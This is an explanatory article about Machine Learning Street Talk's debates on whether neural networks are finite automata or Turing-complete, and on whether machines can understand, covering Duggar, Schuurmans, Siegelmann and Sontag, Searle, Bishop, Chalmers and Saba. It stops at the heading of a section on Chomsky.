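# Machine Learning Street Talk's debates on computation, Turing machines and understanding

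## The podcast and the computer science behind its debates

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a podcast and YouTube channel about artificial intelligence. Tim Scarfe runs it, and Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, is a regular co-host. Since 2020 the hosts and their guests have repeatedly discussed what kind of computer a neural network is and whether any computer could understand or think. A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. The question about kinds of computer belongs to the theory of computation, a branch of mathematics dating from the 1930s, with exact definitions and proofs. Whether a computer could understand is a question for philosophy, where people argue mostly from thought experiments.

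### The show and its recurring subject

Scarfe, Connor Shorten and Yannic Kilcher, who already had their own YouTube channels, started Machine Learning Street Talk together. In the first episode, released on 24 April 2020, they discussed an algorithm that invents its own training problems, and Duggar was one of four special guests. By June 2022 Scarfe and Duggar were running the show jointly, and Kilcher often joined them. The show now credits Scarfe alone with running it and lists Duggar as a regular.

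Early episodes were mostly panels in which the hosts discussed new research papers. Long interviews soon became the main format, many lasting between one and two hours and a few more than three. Scarfe often opens with a long introduction. For example, the neuroscientist Karl Friston doesn't join his first interview until 36 minutes in. The show fairly describes itself as "ridiculously technical", and a listener who doesn't know the vocabulary of computer science will miss a good deal.

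The subject came up almost at once, because of GPT-3. This was OpenAI's 2020 language model, that is, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. In June 2020 the hosts were already discussing whether GPT-3 could reason. In September, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Computation, Bayesian Model Selection, Interactive Articles* (2020), Duggar, Scarfe and Alex Stenlake spent about twelve minutes on the theory of computation itself. That year's Christmas edition had a segment on what it means to understand, followed by one on a paper by Mark Bishop, who came on in person eight weeks later. The main episodes since then are these:

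- 22 September 2020: the hosts' discussion of the theory of computation.
- 4 November 2020: Walid Saba, a specialist in language understanding and a critic of language models.
- 13 December 2020: Karl Friston of University College London, on his free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things persist.
- 19 February 2021: Mark Bishop, emeritus professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, who denies that computers can understand or feel.
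- 8 July 2021: a panel with Saba, Bishop and Gadi Singer of Intel Labs.
- 2 and 7 March 2022: second interviews with Friston and Saba.
- 29 April 2022: a special edition on emergence, with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach among the contributors.
- Later in 2022: the first interview with the linguist Noam Chomsky.
- 2024: conversations between Scarfe and Duggar, in which Duggar argues that neural networks are finite automata.
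- 4 September 2025: Cristopher Moore of the Santa Fe Institute, with some eighteen minutes on Turing-completeness, recursion and intelligence.
- 10 September 2025: Friston again, now on whether present computers could be conscious, which he doubts.
- 8 December 2025: the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, with a debate on Turing-completeness and a comparison of Turing machines with transformers, the network design behind most language models.
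- 23 January 2026: a special edition on metaphors for the brain, with Bach and Chomsky among the speakers, and an interview with the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta on whether the brain is a computer at all.

The podcast still returns to these subjects in smaller ways. In September 2025, Jeremy Berman, whose program had just topped the public leaderboard of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, discussed Turing-completeness with the hosts. In June 2026, the chip designer Thomas Ahle discussed the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the machinery needed to recognise them.

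### Finite automata and the problem of brackets

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and no other memory. It begins in a designated starting state and reads its input one symbol at a time, and a table gives the next state for every combination of current state and input symbol. If the machine is in one of its designated accepting states when the input ends, the answer is yes; otherwise it is no. The table is usually written as a function δ: Q × Σ → Q, where Q is the set of states and Σ the set of symbols. A coin-operated turnstile is a familiar example, with two states (locked, unlocked) and two symbols (coin, push).

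The limits of finite automata all follow from the fact that the machine's current state is its only record of past input. If two different inputs leave the machine in the same state, it will respond identically to whatever input comes next.

The string of brackets (()()) is balanced, while (() and )( are not. A person can check this by keeping a running depth, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The string is balanced if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. A five-state automaton can do this check correctly for strings nested no more than three deep. Four of its states stand for depths 0, 1, 2 and 3. It enters the fifth, a failure state, if the depth falls below zero or rises above three, and then stays there. It therefore rejects (((()))), which is balanced but nested four deep.

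A sixth state would fix that string, but the machine would then fail on the next one. No finite number of states is enough. To prove this, suppose a machine has k states, and feed it k opening brackets in a row. Counting the moment before the first bracket and the moment after each one, there are k + 1 moments but only k states, so the machine must be in the same state at two different depths, i and j, with i smaller than j. Now add i closing brackets in each case. After i opening brackets, this gives a balanced string, which the machine should accept. After j opening brackets, it leaves some unclosed, so the machine should reject the string. But the machine reads the same symbols from the same state, so it gives the same answer both times, and one of the two is wrong. In the five-state machine above, this happens at depths four and five, which both lead to the failure state.

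By the theorem, there is always a limit to how deeply nested the brackets can be before a finite automaton loses track, but how much that matters in practice depends on the task. The number of states doubles with every added bit of memory, so an automaton with 64 bits has about 18 quintillion states. It could follow a single kind of bracket to roughly that depth, far deeper than anyone will ever type. With two kinds of bracket, round and square, it also has to remember the order in which they opened. The number of possible orders doubles with each level, so the same 64 bits are enough only to a depth of 63.

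### Turing machines, and what "computable" means

Alan Turing described the other machine, the Turing machine, in 1936. It has a finite control unit, much like a finite automaton, that reads and writes on a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. The tape can always be extended. At each step, the control unit reads the symbol in the current cell. A fixed, finite table then uses that symbol and the unit's current state to determine which symbol to write there, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state comes next. The table can be written as a function δ: Q × Γ → Q × Γ × {left, right}, where Γ is the set of symbols allowed on the tape.

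This machine can check whether the brackets balance by keeping a tally on the blank tape to the right of the input. It crosses off the first unread bracket, moves right to the tally and adds a mark if the bracket was an opening one. If it was a closing one, the machine erases a mark, or outputs no if there is none to erase. Then it goes back for the next bracket. Once it has crossed off all the brackets, it outputs yes if the tally is empty. This is slow, since the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the length of the string. But the same small table works for any depth of nesting, because the count is on the tape and the control unit needs no extra states for it.

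A finite automaton with a stack, a pile of symbols on which it can add or remove only the top one, can also recognise balanced brackets, even with several kinds of bracket, so the task does not need the full power of a Turing machine. In the Chomsky hierarchy, such machines stand between finite automata and Turing machines, and they recognise exactly the languages that context-free grammars generate. The hosts discussed these grammars just before they came to the theory of computation in September 2020. The brackets example therefore shows a limit of machines whose memory has a fixed bound, but not every machine weaker than a Turing machine has that limit.

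The Turing machine serves as the standard for all computation because of the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following fixed rules step by step, with pencil, unlimited paper and no need for insight. Nobody can prove this as a theorem, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea and the Turing machine is a formal one. The evidence is that attempts to make the idea precise keep turning out to be equivalent. Church's 1936 definition used the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that looks nothing like a Turing machine, but Turing showed that both definitions pick out exactly the same functions.

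The Church–Turing thesis is easy to overstate. It does not cover how fast a computation runs, whether every physical process is a computation, or whether minds are. Turing proved that no Turing machine can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. If the thesis is right, no other step-by-step method can either.

A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Turing described the first example, a "universal" machine that reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then imitates it. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete. A laptop has a fixed amount of memory and therefore a finite, though very large, number of states, which is why the definition allows for as much memory as the computation needs. Duggar and his critics disagree about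 how far that allowance should extend for a neural network.

Even very simple systems can also be Turing-complete. In its references for Moore's episode, Machine Learning Street Talk links to Matthew Cook's proof about Rule 110, a system made of a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The cell becomes 0 if the three values are 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. Cook proved that this system is Turing-complete, provided that the row is endless and starts from a suitable pattern. Few people would call a row of ones and zeros intelligent on that account, so a proof that a neural network is Turing-complete would not by itself show much about how intelligent the network is.

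### Computing, understanding and being conscious

The episodes often run three questions together: what a system can compute, whether it understands anything, and whether it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. For example, Machine Learning Street Talk summarizes Bishop's view as the claim that computers will never "compute everything, understand anything, or feel anything." Turing proved that computers cannot compute everything, and nobody in the debate disputes this. The other two claims rest on philosophical argument, and each needs its own, since a system might understand a sentence without feeling anything, and an animal can presumably feel pain without understanding a word.

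Computationalism, the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation, could connect the question of what a machine can compute to the question of whether it understands. If computationalism is true, a machine that cannot run the right computation cannot have a mind. Even then, Turing-completeness does not guarantee a mind and may not be necessary for one. A Turing-complete system can run the right program, if there is one, but may never do so. A finite automaton might also be able to run it if a mind needs only a bounded amount of memory, and human brains are limited in size. If computationalism is false, no result about automata or Turing machines will show that a machine understands.

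The best-known attack on computationalism is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, he matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and copies out the prescribed answers, and the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. He understands none of it, and Searle argues that a computer has nothing the man lacks, since it too only manipulates symbols by rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion, that a program can make a computer appear to understand language without producing real understanding, from a broader one, that minds are not computational systems and must result from biological processes. The "systems reply" is that the man is only a part, like a processor, and the whole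 system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he is the whole system, and he would still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply say that this begs the question, because the memorised rules might support an understanding that the man himself has no access to. According to the "robot reply", symbols get their meaning from contact with the world, so a computer with cameras and arms could come to mean something by "hamburger". Searle responds that the camera only sends the man more symbols, and he has no idea that they come from a camera. Neither exchange has ended in agreement, and much depends on whether one trusts the intuition that there is no understanding anywhere in the room.

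The argument still comes up regularly on the show. It took up about ten minutes of Bishop's 2021 interview, and Searle came up again with Chirimuuta in January 2026 and with the data scientist Jeremy Howard that March. The argument also bears on the hosts' other question, because a man who follows written rules with pencil and paper is almost exactly the figure Turing had in mind when he designed his machine. With unlimited paper and a suitable rulebook, the room is Turing-complete. Searle can therefore grant the computer all the computing power that the Church–Turing thesis allows without weakening his objection.

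## Keith Duggar's argument that neural networks are finite automata

Duggar argues that a neural network is a finite automaton and so lacks the full power of a Turing machine. If he is right, there are some tasks that an ordinary program can do at any length but a network can do only up to a fixed length. The mathematics is short and correct for a language model on its own. People disagree about what happens once the model has somewhere to write, and about whether the limit ever matters in practice.

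### Counting the states of a language model

The argument starts from three facts about a language model in use. Its weights, the connection strengths set during training, no longer change. It calculates with numbers of limited precision. Its context window, the text it can take in at once, holds a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million. Each of the million places can hold any of the 100,000 tokens, which makes

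100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000

possible full contexts. That is a one with five million zeros after it, and it is still finite. If the model always writes its likeliest next token, the current context settles what comes next, so the contexts behave like the states of a finite automaton. Writing a token takes the model from one state to another, and once the window is full the oldest token drops out to make room. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, starts from the same conclusion, although his aim is to show a way round it. Chatbots usually pick at random among the likelier tokens, but that only makes the moves between states random and adds no states.

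The point about precision is not strictly necessary here, because a function from finitely many contexts to finitely many tokens is a finite table, however precise the network's internal numbers are. Precision does matter for recurrent networks, which carry numbers from one step to the next and could store unlimited information in them if the numbers had unlimited digits.

A model left to write forever, always choosing the most likely token, must therefore either stop or return to an earlier context, after which it repeats itself. But at a hundred tokens a second, ten billion years of writing comes to about 3 × 10^19 tokens, far fewer than the 10^5,000,000 possible contexts. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a loop within any observable time, though a model can fall into one much sooner for other reasons. The length of the window is the tighter limit. If a document is longer than the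 window, the model can't have the first and last pages in context together, so it has to keep notes on whatever it needs from the first page.

### Laptops and brains are finite too

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has 128 billion bits and therefore about 10^38,500,000,000 possible states. That is far more than the language model has, but it is finite, and presumably the number of states in a brain is too. If having finitely many states is enough to make something a finite automaton, then every physical computer is one, and we learn nothing about language models in particular by calling them finite automata.

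The usual answer in computer science is to ask what has to change when the memory grows. A sorting program has no built-in maximum, so it runs unchanged on a machine with twice the memory and can sort longer lists there. If a laptop runs out of space, its owner can plug in a drive, just as a person doing sums can fetch more paper. A language model with a fixed window, however, doesn't benefit from extra memory in the computer until someone enlarges the window or connects the model to storage.

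The answer separates a laptop from a bare network, but not from a network that can read and write files. In that case, the network acts as a Turing machine's finite control unit and the files act as the tape. So it can be true both that neural networks are finite automata and that systems built around them are Turing-complete, and anyone drawing conclusions about "AI" has to say which they mean.

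### Storing a tape in a single number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine, a well-known result that seems to contradict Duggar outright. Each unit in their network holds a number between 0 and 1. At every step, the unit takes a weighted sum of the units' values, adds a constant, and changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

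They begin by replacing the tape with two stacks, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for the cells to the right. Moving the head then means taking a symbol off one stack and putting one on the other. Each stack goes into a single number. If its symbols from the top down are b₁, b₂ and so on, each of them 0 or 1, the number is

q = Σ (2bᵢ + 1)/4ⁱ

In base 4, this writes the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 underneath is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The network can work on it using only multiplication by constants, addition and clipping:

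- To read the top symbol, it clips 4q − 2. For 13/16 this is 1.25, which clips to 1. If the top symbol were 0, q would be less than 1/2 and the answer would be 0.
- To push a symbol b, it computes q/4 + (2b + 1)/4. Pushing 0 onto the example gives 13/64 + 1/4 = 29/64.
- To pop the top symbol b, it computes 4q − (2b + 1). For 13/16 this is 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, which is the stack holding only 0.
- To find out whether the stack is empty, it clips 4q, which gives 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other.

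With these digits, a stack with 0 on top always has a value between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4, which leaves a gap between them. In ordinary binary the two values can be arbitrarily close (0.0111… and 0.1000…), so no fixed weighted sum followed by clipping could always separate them.

The simulation is also quick, taking about four network steps for each Turing machine step plus some time to read the input, and 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine. But each symbol takes up one base-4 digit, or two bits. A 16-bit number used entirely for the stack holds eight symbols, and pushing a ninth shifts the bottom one off the end. Two such stacks make a tape of sixteen cells. The proof therefore needs numbers whose precision grows with the computation, which no chip provides. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that if the units can only be 0 or 1, the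 network can do no more than a finite automaton. The same limit applies to units with 65,536 possible values, although the automaton has more states.

So Duggar can accept the theorem, which describes what a network could do with unlimited precision. Siegelmann and Sontag say that if the weights can be any real number, a network could even compute functions that no Turing machine can.

### Schuurmans's two simulations

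Schuurmans, who works at Google and the University of Alberta, set out to simulate a universal Turing machine using existing language models, without changing their weights. He chose U15,2, which Neary and Woods published in 2009. It has only 15 states and two tape symbols, so its transition table has 30 entries.

For the 2023 paper, Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and gave it an external memory, a dictionary that matches names to stored values. The dictionary stores each cell of the tape as an entry, along with the position of the head and a prompt for each of the 15 states. Suppose the machine is in state A and the head is at cell 42, which holds a 0. A short program fetches the prompt for A, inserts the 0 and sends the text to the model. The model replies with a line of code that puts 0 in cell 42, adds one to the position and selects the prompt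 for state B. The program carries out those instructions and repeats the process. One state does the same thing for both symbols, so there are 29 cases to test rather than 30. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the randomness turned off, and the model got every one right.

The same prompt always produces the same reply, so 29 correct answers are enough to guarantee a computation of any length, provided that the dictionary can grow without limit. The model's contribution is a table with 29 entries. Schuurmans says even those were hard to get. Some other models failed, the prompts took a lot of engineering, and he couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

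Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the dictionary and the program that interpreted the replies. They used gemini-1.5-pro-001, another Google model, and had it simulate U15,2 through a Lag system, a kind of machine that Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols (two, in this case), finds the matching rule, adds that rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. Everything in memory therefore reaches the front eventually, even though the system never reads more than two symbols at once.

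Translating U15,2 into this form takes 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. The researchers put the rules into one long prompt, followed it with each pair of symbols in turn, and found that Gemini gave the right output for all 2,027. The method is impractical, though. With 100 symbols in the queue, moving the Turing machine's head one step left takes 200 calls to the model, and by their formula moving it one step right takes 980,400.

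Schuurmans and colleagues call the model "unaided", but whether that's fair depends on how it reads and writes. A language model normally continues from the end of the most recent text. Here it reads from near the front of a string that may be far longer than its window, and its output is added to the other end. Something outside the model has to store the string and move the window along it. That is much less help than in 2023, but the string is effectively a tape, and the model doesn't contain it. Of the 2,027 rules, 16 write two symbols instead of one, and only these can lengthen the string. Without them, the system is limited to the space its input took up and is no longer universal.

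The paper also shows that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine under the same reading and writing scheme. I expect Duggar's side to like this result.

A 4-gram model is just a table that maps the last few symbols to the next ones, and nobody considers it a mind or a good language model. The universality comes mostly from the loop and the growing string, and the network only has to look up entries correctly.

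Machine Learning Street Talk lists both Schuurmans papers and a 1995 version of Siegelmann's work among the references for its December 2025 episode with Pedro Domingos. Domingos came on to present Tensor Logic, a programming language meant to combine neural networks with logical rules, and about eleven minutes of the episode went to the debate on Turing-completeness.

### Whether training finds such programs

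A network could be Turing-complete in theory and still never learn to use that capability. This claim is separate from the claim that neural networks are finite automata, and counting states can't settle it. Scarfe and Duggar discussed the difficulty of training Turing-complete systems in a conversation recorded on 11 October 2024, which MLST released as one of its hosts-only "philosophical steakhouse" episodes.

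A network with a stack attached may not learn to use it. Suppose the network is trained on strings of brackets nested no more than 20 deep. A 22-state automaton, a larger version of the five-state bracket checker, would get every example right, and so would a network that uses its stack to count. Since both get the same score, nothing in the data favours the one that would still work at depth 21.

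Training also adjusts the weights in small steps, which works best when a small adjustment makes a small difference to the result. But a symbol is either pushed onto a stack or it isn't. Researchers have worked around this by letting networks push a symbol partially, but small errors can then build up on long inputs. In at least one such design, the researchers rounded the stack operations to make them stable on strings longer than the training examples.

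Schuurmans and colleagues partly agree, writing that proofs like Siegelmann and Sontag's show that suitable weights exist but don't address whether a network could learn them from data. But they also cite experiments in which recurrent networks with a stack or queue did learn rich language structures.

Gemini simulated U15,2 by following rules that the researchers put in its prompt. Nobody had trained it for this task, and training only had to produce a model that follows such rules reliably. That is easier to learn than a universal machine, and it may be all that a useful system needs. The researchers also conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already, and that training merely makes its behaviour intelligible to people. They call this "admittedly extreme" and have no proof. If they're right, Turing-completeness doesn't require training,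 and what matters is whether training yields methods that keep working on inputs longer than any in the training data.

### o1-preview and the debate with Liron Shapira

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason longer before answering. Scarfe and Duggar devoted an episode to whether this was really reasoning. According to MLST's chapter list, they spent eight minutes comparing neural networks with Turing machines and later about twenty minutes testing o1-preview on a logic puzzle.

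The puzzle was Duggar's brain teaser about a pillar with four holes. In the notes to his podcast Doom Debates, Liron Shapira wrote that October that language models couldn't solve it yet. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reports that o1-preview had already solved every text-based reasoning puzzle its author had used in earlier articles, and that he found it surprisingly hard to write new ones it couldn't solve.

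Neither result has much to do with finite automata. A brain teaser that a person can work through on a sheet of paper doesn't need a million tokens of memory. A model that fails at it lacks some skill, and a better model with the same kind of finite memory might succeed.

Shapira, whose podcast is about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, released a two-hour response to the episode on 18 September, and Duggar came on the podcast to argue with him in person on 8 October. They debated whether the distinction between finite automata and Turing machines is useful for understanding what current language models can't do. Shapira conceded a point after five minutes on whether language models are Turing machines. They then discussed whether a model ever needs more than a megabyte of context, and whether the mathematician Terence Tao is a Turing machine.

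A megabyte is roughly 170,000 words of English, or a couple of novels. No one can keep that much exact text in their head while working, so any advantage Tao has here comes from paper, and a model can have the equivalent of paper.

They then spent fifteen minutes on how people and language models factor numbers. Factoring is a natural example for Duggar's side because someone who can test divisors one by one can in principle factor a number of any length, given enough time and paper, whereas a model with no external memory can't take in a number longer than its window. In practice, time runs out before memory does. A 617-digit number, the size used in a common form of encryption, would fit into a million-token window more than a thousand times over. But testing its possible divisors could mean trying around 10^308 of them, and neither unlimited paper nor a longer window would make that feasible.

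### What AI mathematics says about the limit

Mathematics has since provided a much harder test than brain teasers. In the May 2026 livestream *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate*, Shapira explained an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős that a GPT model had just resolved.

This result rules out the inference that a network can't do deep mathematics because it is a finite automaton. It doesn't refute the claim that the model's network is a finite automaton. No single proof could, because a proof is a finite text, and for any finite text there is a finite automaton that prints it.

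Finite memory would begin to matter when a piece of work was too long for the context window. The model would then have to keep most of the work in files and read back the parts it needed. Duggar's theorem applies to the network within this system. It would limit the whole system only if the storage couldn't grow or the network couldn't use it reliably. Whether the network can use it reliably depends on training and skill, which we can't assess by counting states.

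## Why Bishop, Saba and Chomsky doubt that these machines understand

Mark Bishop, Walid Saba and Noam Chomsky would keep their doubts even if Duggar were wrong and a neural network had an endless tape. Bishop holds that no computer program could understand or feel anything. Saba thinks a program might understand language, but not by learning statistical patterns from text. Chomsky objects to language models as science, because he thinks we can learn nothing about human language from them, however well they work. A model that gets hard sentences right is therefore evidence against Saba's view but not against Bishop's.

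### A rock that runs a program

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, Bishop (2021) uses the Chinese room to argue against machine understanding and Gödel's theorem to argue against machine insight in mathematics. He argues against machine feeling with his own "Dancing with Pixies" argument, which he built on a 1988 proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. According to the contents list of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning won't fix it* (2021), he and the hosts spent about three minutes on the pixies argument and about ten more on whether a computation exists only relative to an observer.

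Bishop's example uses a machine that Turing described in 1950, a wheel with three positions, Q1, Q2 and Q3, that clicks round once a second unless a brake holds it. Suppose the wheel starts at Q1 and the brake is on only for the first click. The other object in the example is a rock. Gravity and radiation from outside keep disturbing the rock, so the exact state of its particles never repeats. Its successive states are labelled r0, r1 and so on.

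| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | Q1 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q1 | Q2 |
| Rock | r0 | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 |

Let "Q1" stand for r0, r1 or r4, "Q2" for r2 or r5, and "Q3" for r3. Under this mapping, the rock goes through the same states as the wheel, in the same order.

The same argument applies to a computer. Once we fix its program, its input and how long it runs, it goes through a single list of states, as the wheel does, and the rock can match a list of any length. Suppose a robot sees red purely because its computer goes through a certain list. The rock goes through that list too, so it also sees red, and so does everything else. The pixies in Bishop's argument are these minds that would exist everywhere. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that running a program can't be what makes anything conscious. A panpsychist, who already believes that mind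 is present throughout matter, could accept that the rock is conscious and keep computationalism.

An obvious objection is that we can write the mapping only after watching the wheel. Douglas Hofstadter objected to such mappings for this kind of reason and said they were not science. In *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop answers that engineers also choose a mapping when they decide that five volts means "true". He adds that a second run with the same input would give the same list, so we would then know the list in advance.

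### What the rock would have done otherwise

The philosopher David Chalmers has a better objection, which is that the rock copies only one run of the wheel. If someone had put the brake back on at second 2, the wheel would have stayed at Q2, but the rock would still have gone on to r3, which the mapping labels Q3. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) therefore counts a physical system as implementing an automaton only if it would follow every rule in the automaton's table, including rules for inputs it never received. A wind-up toy could copy a stretch of somebody's life in the same way, but Chalmers says it wouldn't be thinking, because thinking requires being able to respond differently if circumstances were different.

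Chalmers concedes that any object with a clock and a dial that stays where it is put implements every automaton that takes no input, so he agrees that such automata can't be what minds are. Adding input only partly solves the problem. If a device that always outputs 0 is given a dial and a recorder that stores all its inputs, then by the definition above it implements a program that tests whether each number is prime and outputs 0 either way. He admits that this is counterintuitive.

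Chalmers responds by describing a program's state as a list of separate parts, like the cells on a tape. Each part must correspond to its own region of the physical object, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. A finite machine of this kind can compute no more than an ordinary finite automaton, but very few objects have the structure to implement it. If Chalmers is right, Duggar can accurately call a network a "finite automaton" and still leave out most of what bears on whether the network has a mind.

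In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies by imagining a robot looking at a red square. The robot runs a full program of the kind Chalmers requires and, by assumption, has a vivid experience of red. An engineer then goes through the program and, at each branching point, deletes the branches this run doesn't use. After every deletion the robot still goes through the same states and still reports red. By the end the program has no branches left and can only follow one fixed sequence. If the branches were necessary for the experience, the red must have faded at some point because the engineer deleted code that was never going to run, which Bishop finds incredible.

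This is the strongest part of his case, and Chalmers says in a note to the 1996 paper that a similar argument by Tim Maudlin needs an in-depth treatment of its own. But the stripped robot still differs from a rock, because it has a processor that reads instructions and changes memory cells, and what is in one cell still affects what happens in others. To extend the argument to the rock, Bishop must also assume that only the sequence of overall states matters. Chalmers denies this when he asks for separate, interacting parts. One could therefore agree with Bishop about the unused branches and still hold that the rock feels nothing.

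When Chalmers objected in conversation that the stripped robot had become a clockwork toy, Bishop answered with the example of a broken camera that leaves a red square permanently in the robot's image memory. The robot no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program is unchanged, so presumably it goes on seeing red, as a person might in a hallucination. This reply is weaker because the program would still react if the contents of the image memory changed. Chalmers had already said that the brain of a person whose senses have all failed would likewise respond if something stimulated the visual cortex.

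### From feeling to understanding

Even if the pixies argument succeeds, it only addresses feeling. Peter Fletcher, a computer scientist at Keele University, pointed out to Bishop that recognising a sentence also depends on how a machine would have treated other sentences. Bishop accepts that understanding a language may depend on this, but denies that experience does. To argue that machines don't understand, he relies on the Chinese room and on the view that understanding is partly a feeling. He notes that Searle in his room could respond correctly to a joke in Chinese but would never find it funny. Someone who thinks that understanding a joke means being able to explain it, adapt it and tell when it would offend won't accept that understanding is partly a feeling.

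The argument about mathematics comes from John Lucas and Roger Penrose. Suppose a procedure A contains every sound method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. We number all the computations that take one number as input, and A(p, n) stops only if computation p, given n, runs forever. A(n, n) is itself a computation on one number, so it has a number, say k. Then A(k, k) is the same as computation k given k. If it stopped, that would show that it never stops, which is a contradiction, so it never stops. We have just shown this, but A can't, because it would have to stop to do so. Penrose concludes that mathematicians aren't following A.

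The usual reply is that we know A(k, k) never stops only if we know that A is sound. A program can also prove that *if* A is sound, A(k, k) runs forever, and it's doubtful that people could prove more than that about a procedure complicated enough to capture all of mathematics. Bishop doesn't defend the argument in detail but observes that logicians disagree about exactly where the mistake is, which is a weak reason to rely on the argument.

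He also ends the 2021 paper by predicting that an "unbridgeable gap" will remain between machines and people in general problem solving. That doesn't follow from the Chinese room, where the answers are as good as a native speaker's, or from the pixies. The prediction also looks less plausible now that a GPT model has resolved Erdős's geometry conjecture.

### Saba and the missing text

When a waiter says that the corner table wants another beer, everyone knows that the people at the table want it. Saba calls this the "missing text phenomenon". Speakers leave out whatever they can assume the listener knows, to save effort, and the listener has to put it back. In his 2021 essay for The Gradient, *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, he argues that understanding consists of restoring the missing text, which a program without our shared background knowledge can't do.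 When he first came on the show in 2020, Machine Learning Street Talk summarised his position similarly and added that machines lack a "typed ontology", a catalogue of the kinds of things there are and what can be true of each.

His best-known example is this sentence:

*The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small.*

In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small," "it" refers to the suitcase. If "small" is changed to "big," "it" refers to the trophy. Saba argues that "small" and "big" appear in the same contexts about equally often, so a system can't use statistics to tell the two sentences apart. He says more examples wouldn't help much, because a system with no general idea of a container would have to learn about bags, suitcases and briefcases separately. He estimates that it would need roughly 40,000,000 variations. In what he calls a formal proof,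 he also argues that learning from data is a kind of compression, while understanding means uncompressing what a speaker said, so machine learning and language understanding contradict each other.

A statistical model can learn more than these arguments imply. A language model assigns probabilities to whole passages, and after "did not fit in the suitcase because", the words "the trophy was too big" are more likely than "the suitcase was too big". Neural networks also represent words with similar uses by similar numbers, so much of what a model learns about suitcases carries over to briefcases. Uncompressing a message requires a codebook, and a compressed record of an enormous amount of text could serve as one, because somebody has usually spelled out in a manual or a children's book what people leave out of a conversation.

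Test results were also evidence against Saba's view. Sentences like the one about the trophy make up the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history of the test by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, reports that language models with extra training on such sentences had scored above 90% by 2019, two years before Saba's essay. These results show that a system that learns from text can resolve this kind of sentence without anyone building in a catalogue of containers, though a few hundred sentences can't establish that it has common sense in general.

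Saba partly changed his mind. In March 2022, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Natural Language Understanding*, he was still comparing language models to trying to memorise infinity with a big lookup table. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why machines will never rule the world* (2022), from 16 December, list his "change of heart". He now said that networks had learned non-trivial aspects of language from text alone, and that Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and a thousand bright engineers couldn't have built the same competence by hand. Duggar agreed that this was a huge step but said there was still a lot of work in the "other 5%".

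Saba (2023), in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, credits the models with syntax and "quite a bit of semantics". He attributes their success to working upwards from how people use language, and he wants to do the same with explicit symbols in place of numerical weights. Here he disagrees with Chomsky, whose side he otherwise takes. He told Lynch (2023), in *EAI Researcher*, that nobody knows enough about the mind to design a language system from general principles, so anyone who tries is "playing God". But Saba (2024), in *Reinterpreting ‘the Company a Word Keeps’*, still argues that whatever a model knows about language is buried in millions of weights that mean nothing individually, so nobody can explain its answers.

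He also argues that language models of any size will always fail on certain sentences. In the 2023 paper, he asked a model who wanted the beer in "the loud omelet wants another beer", and it replied that omelets don't drink. When told to "put the book on the table in the briefcase", it took the table to be inside the briefcase. It also accepted replacing "the capital of Spain" with "Madrid" in a sentence about what John thinks, which resulted in John thinking that Madrid was not always Madrid.

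These are real mistakes, but Saba prints only one answer to each question, from a 2023 model, which isn't enough to support "always". Some of his marking is also debatable. He marks the model wrong for saying that "informed" modifies "talk" in "Mary gave a very informed talk", because Mary was the informed one, but most grammar books would give the same answer as the model.

### Chomsky and impossible languages

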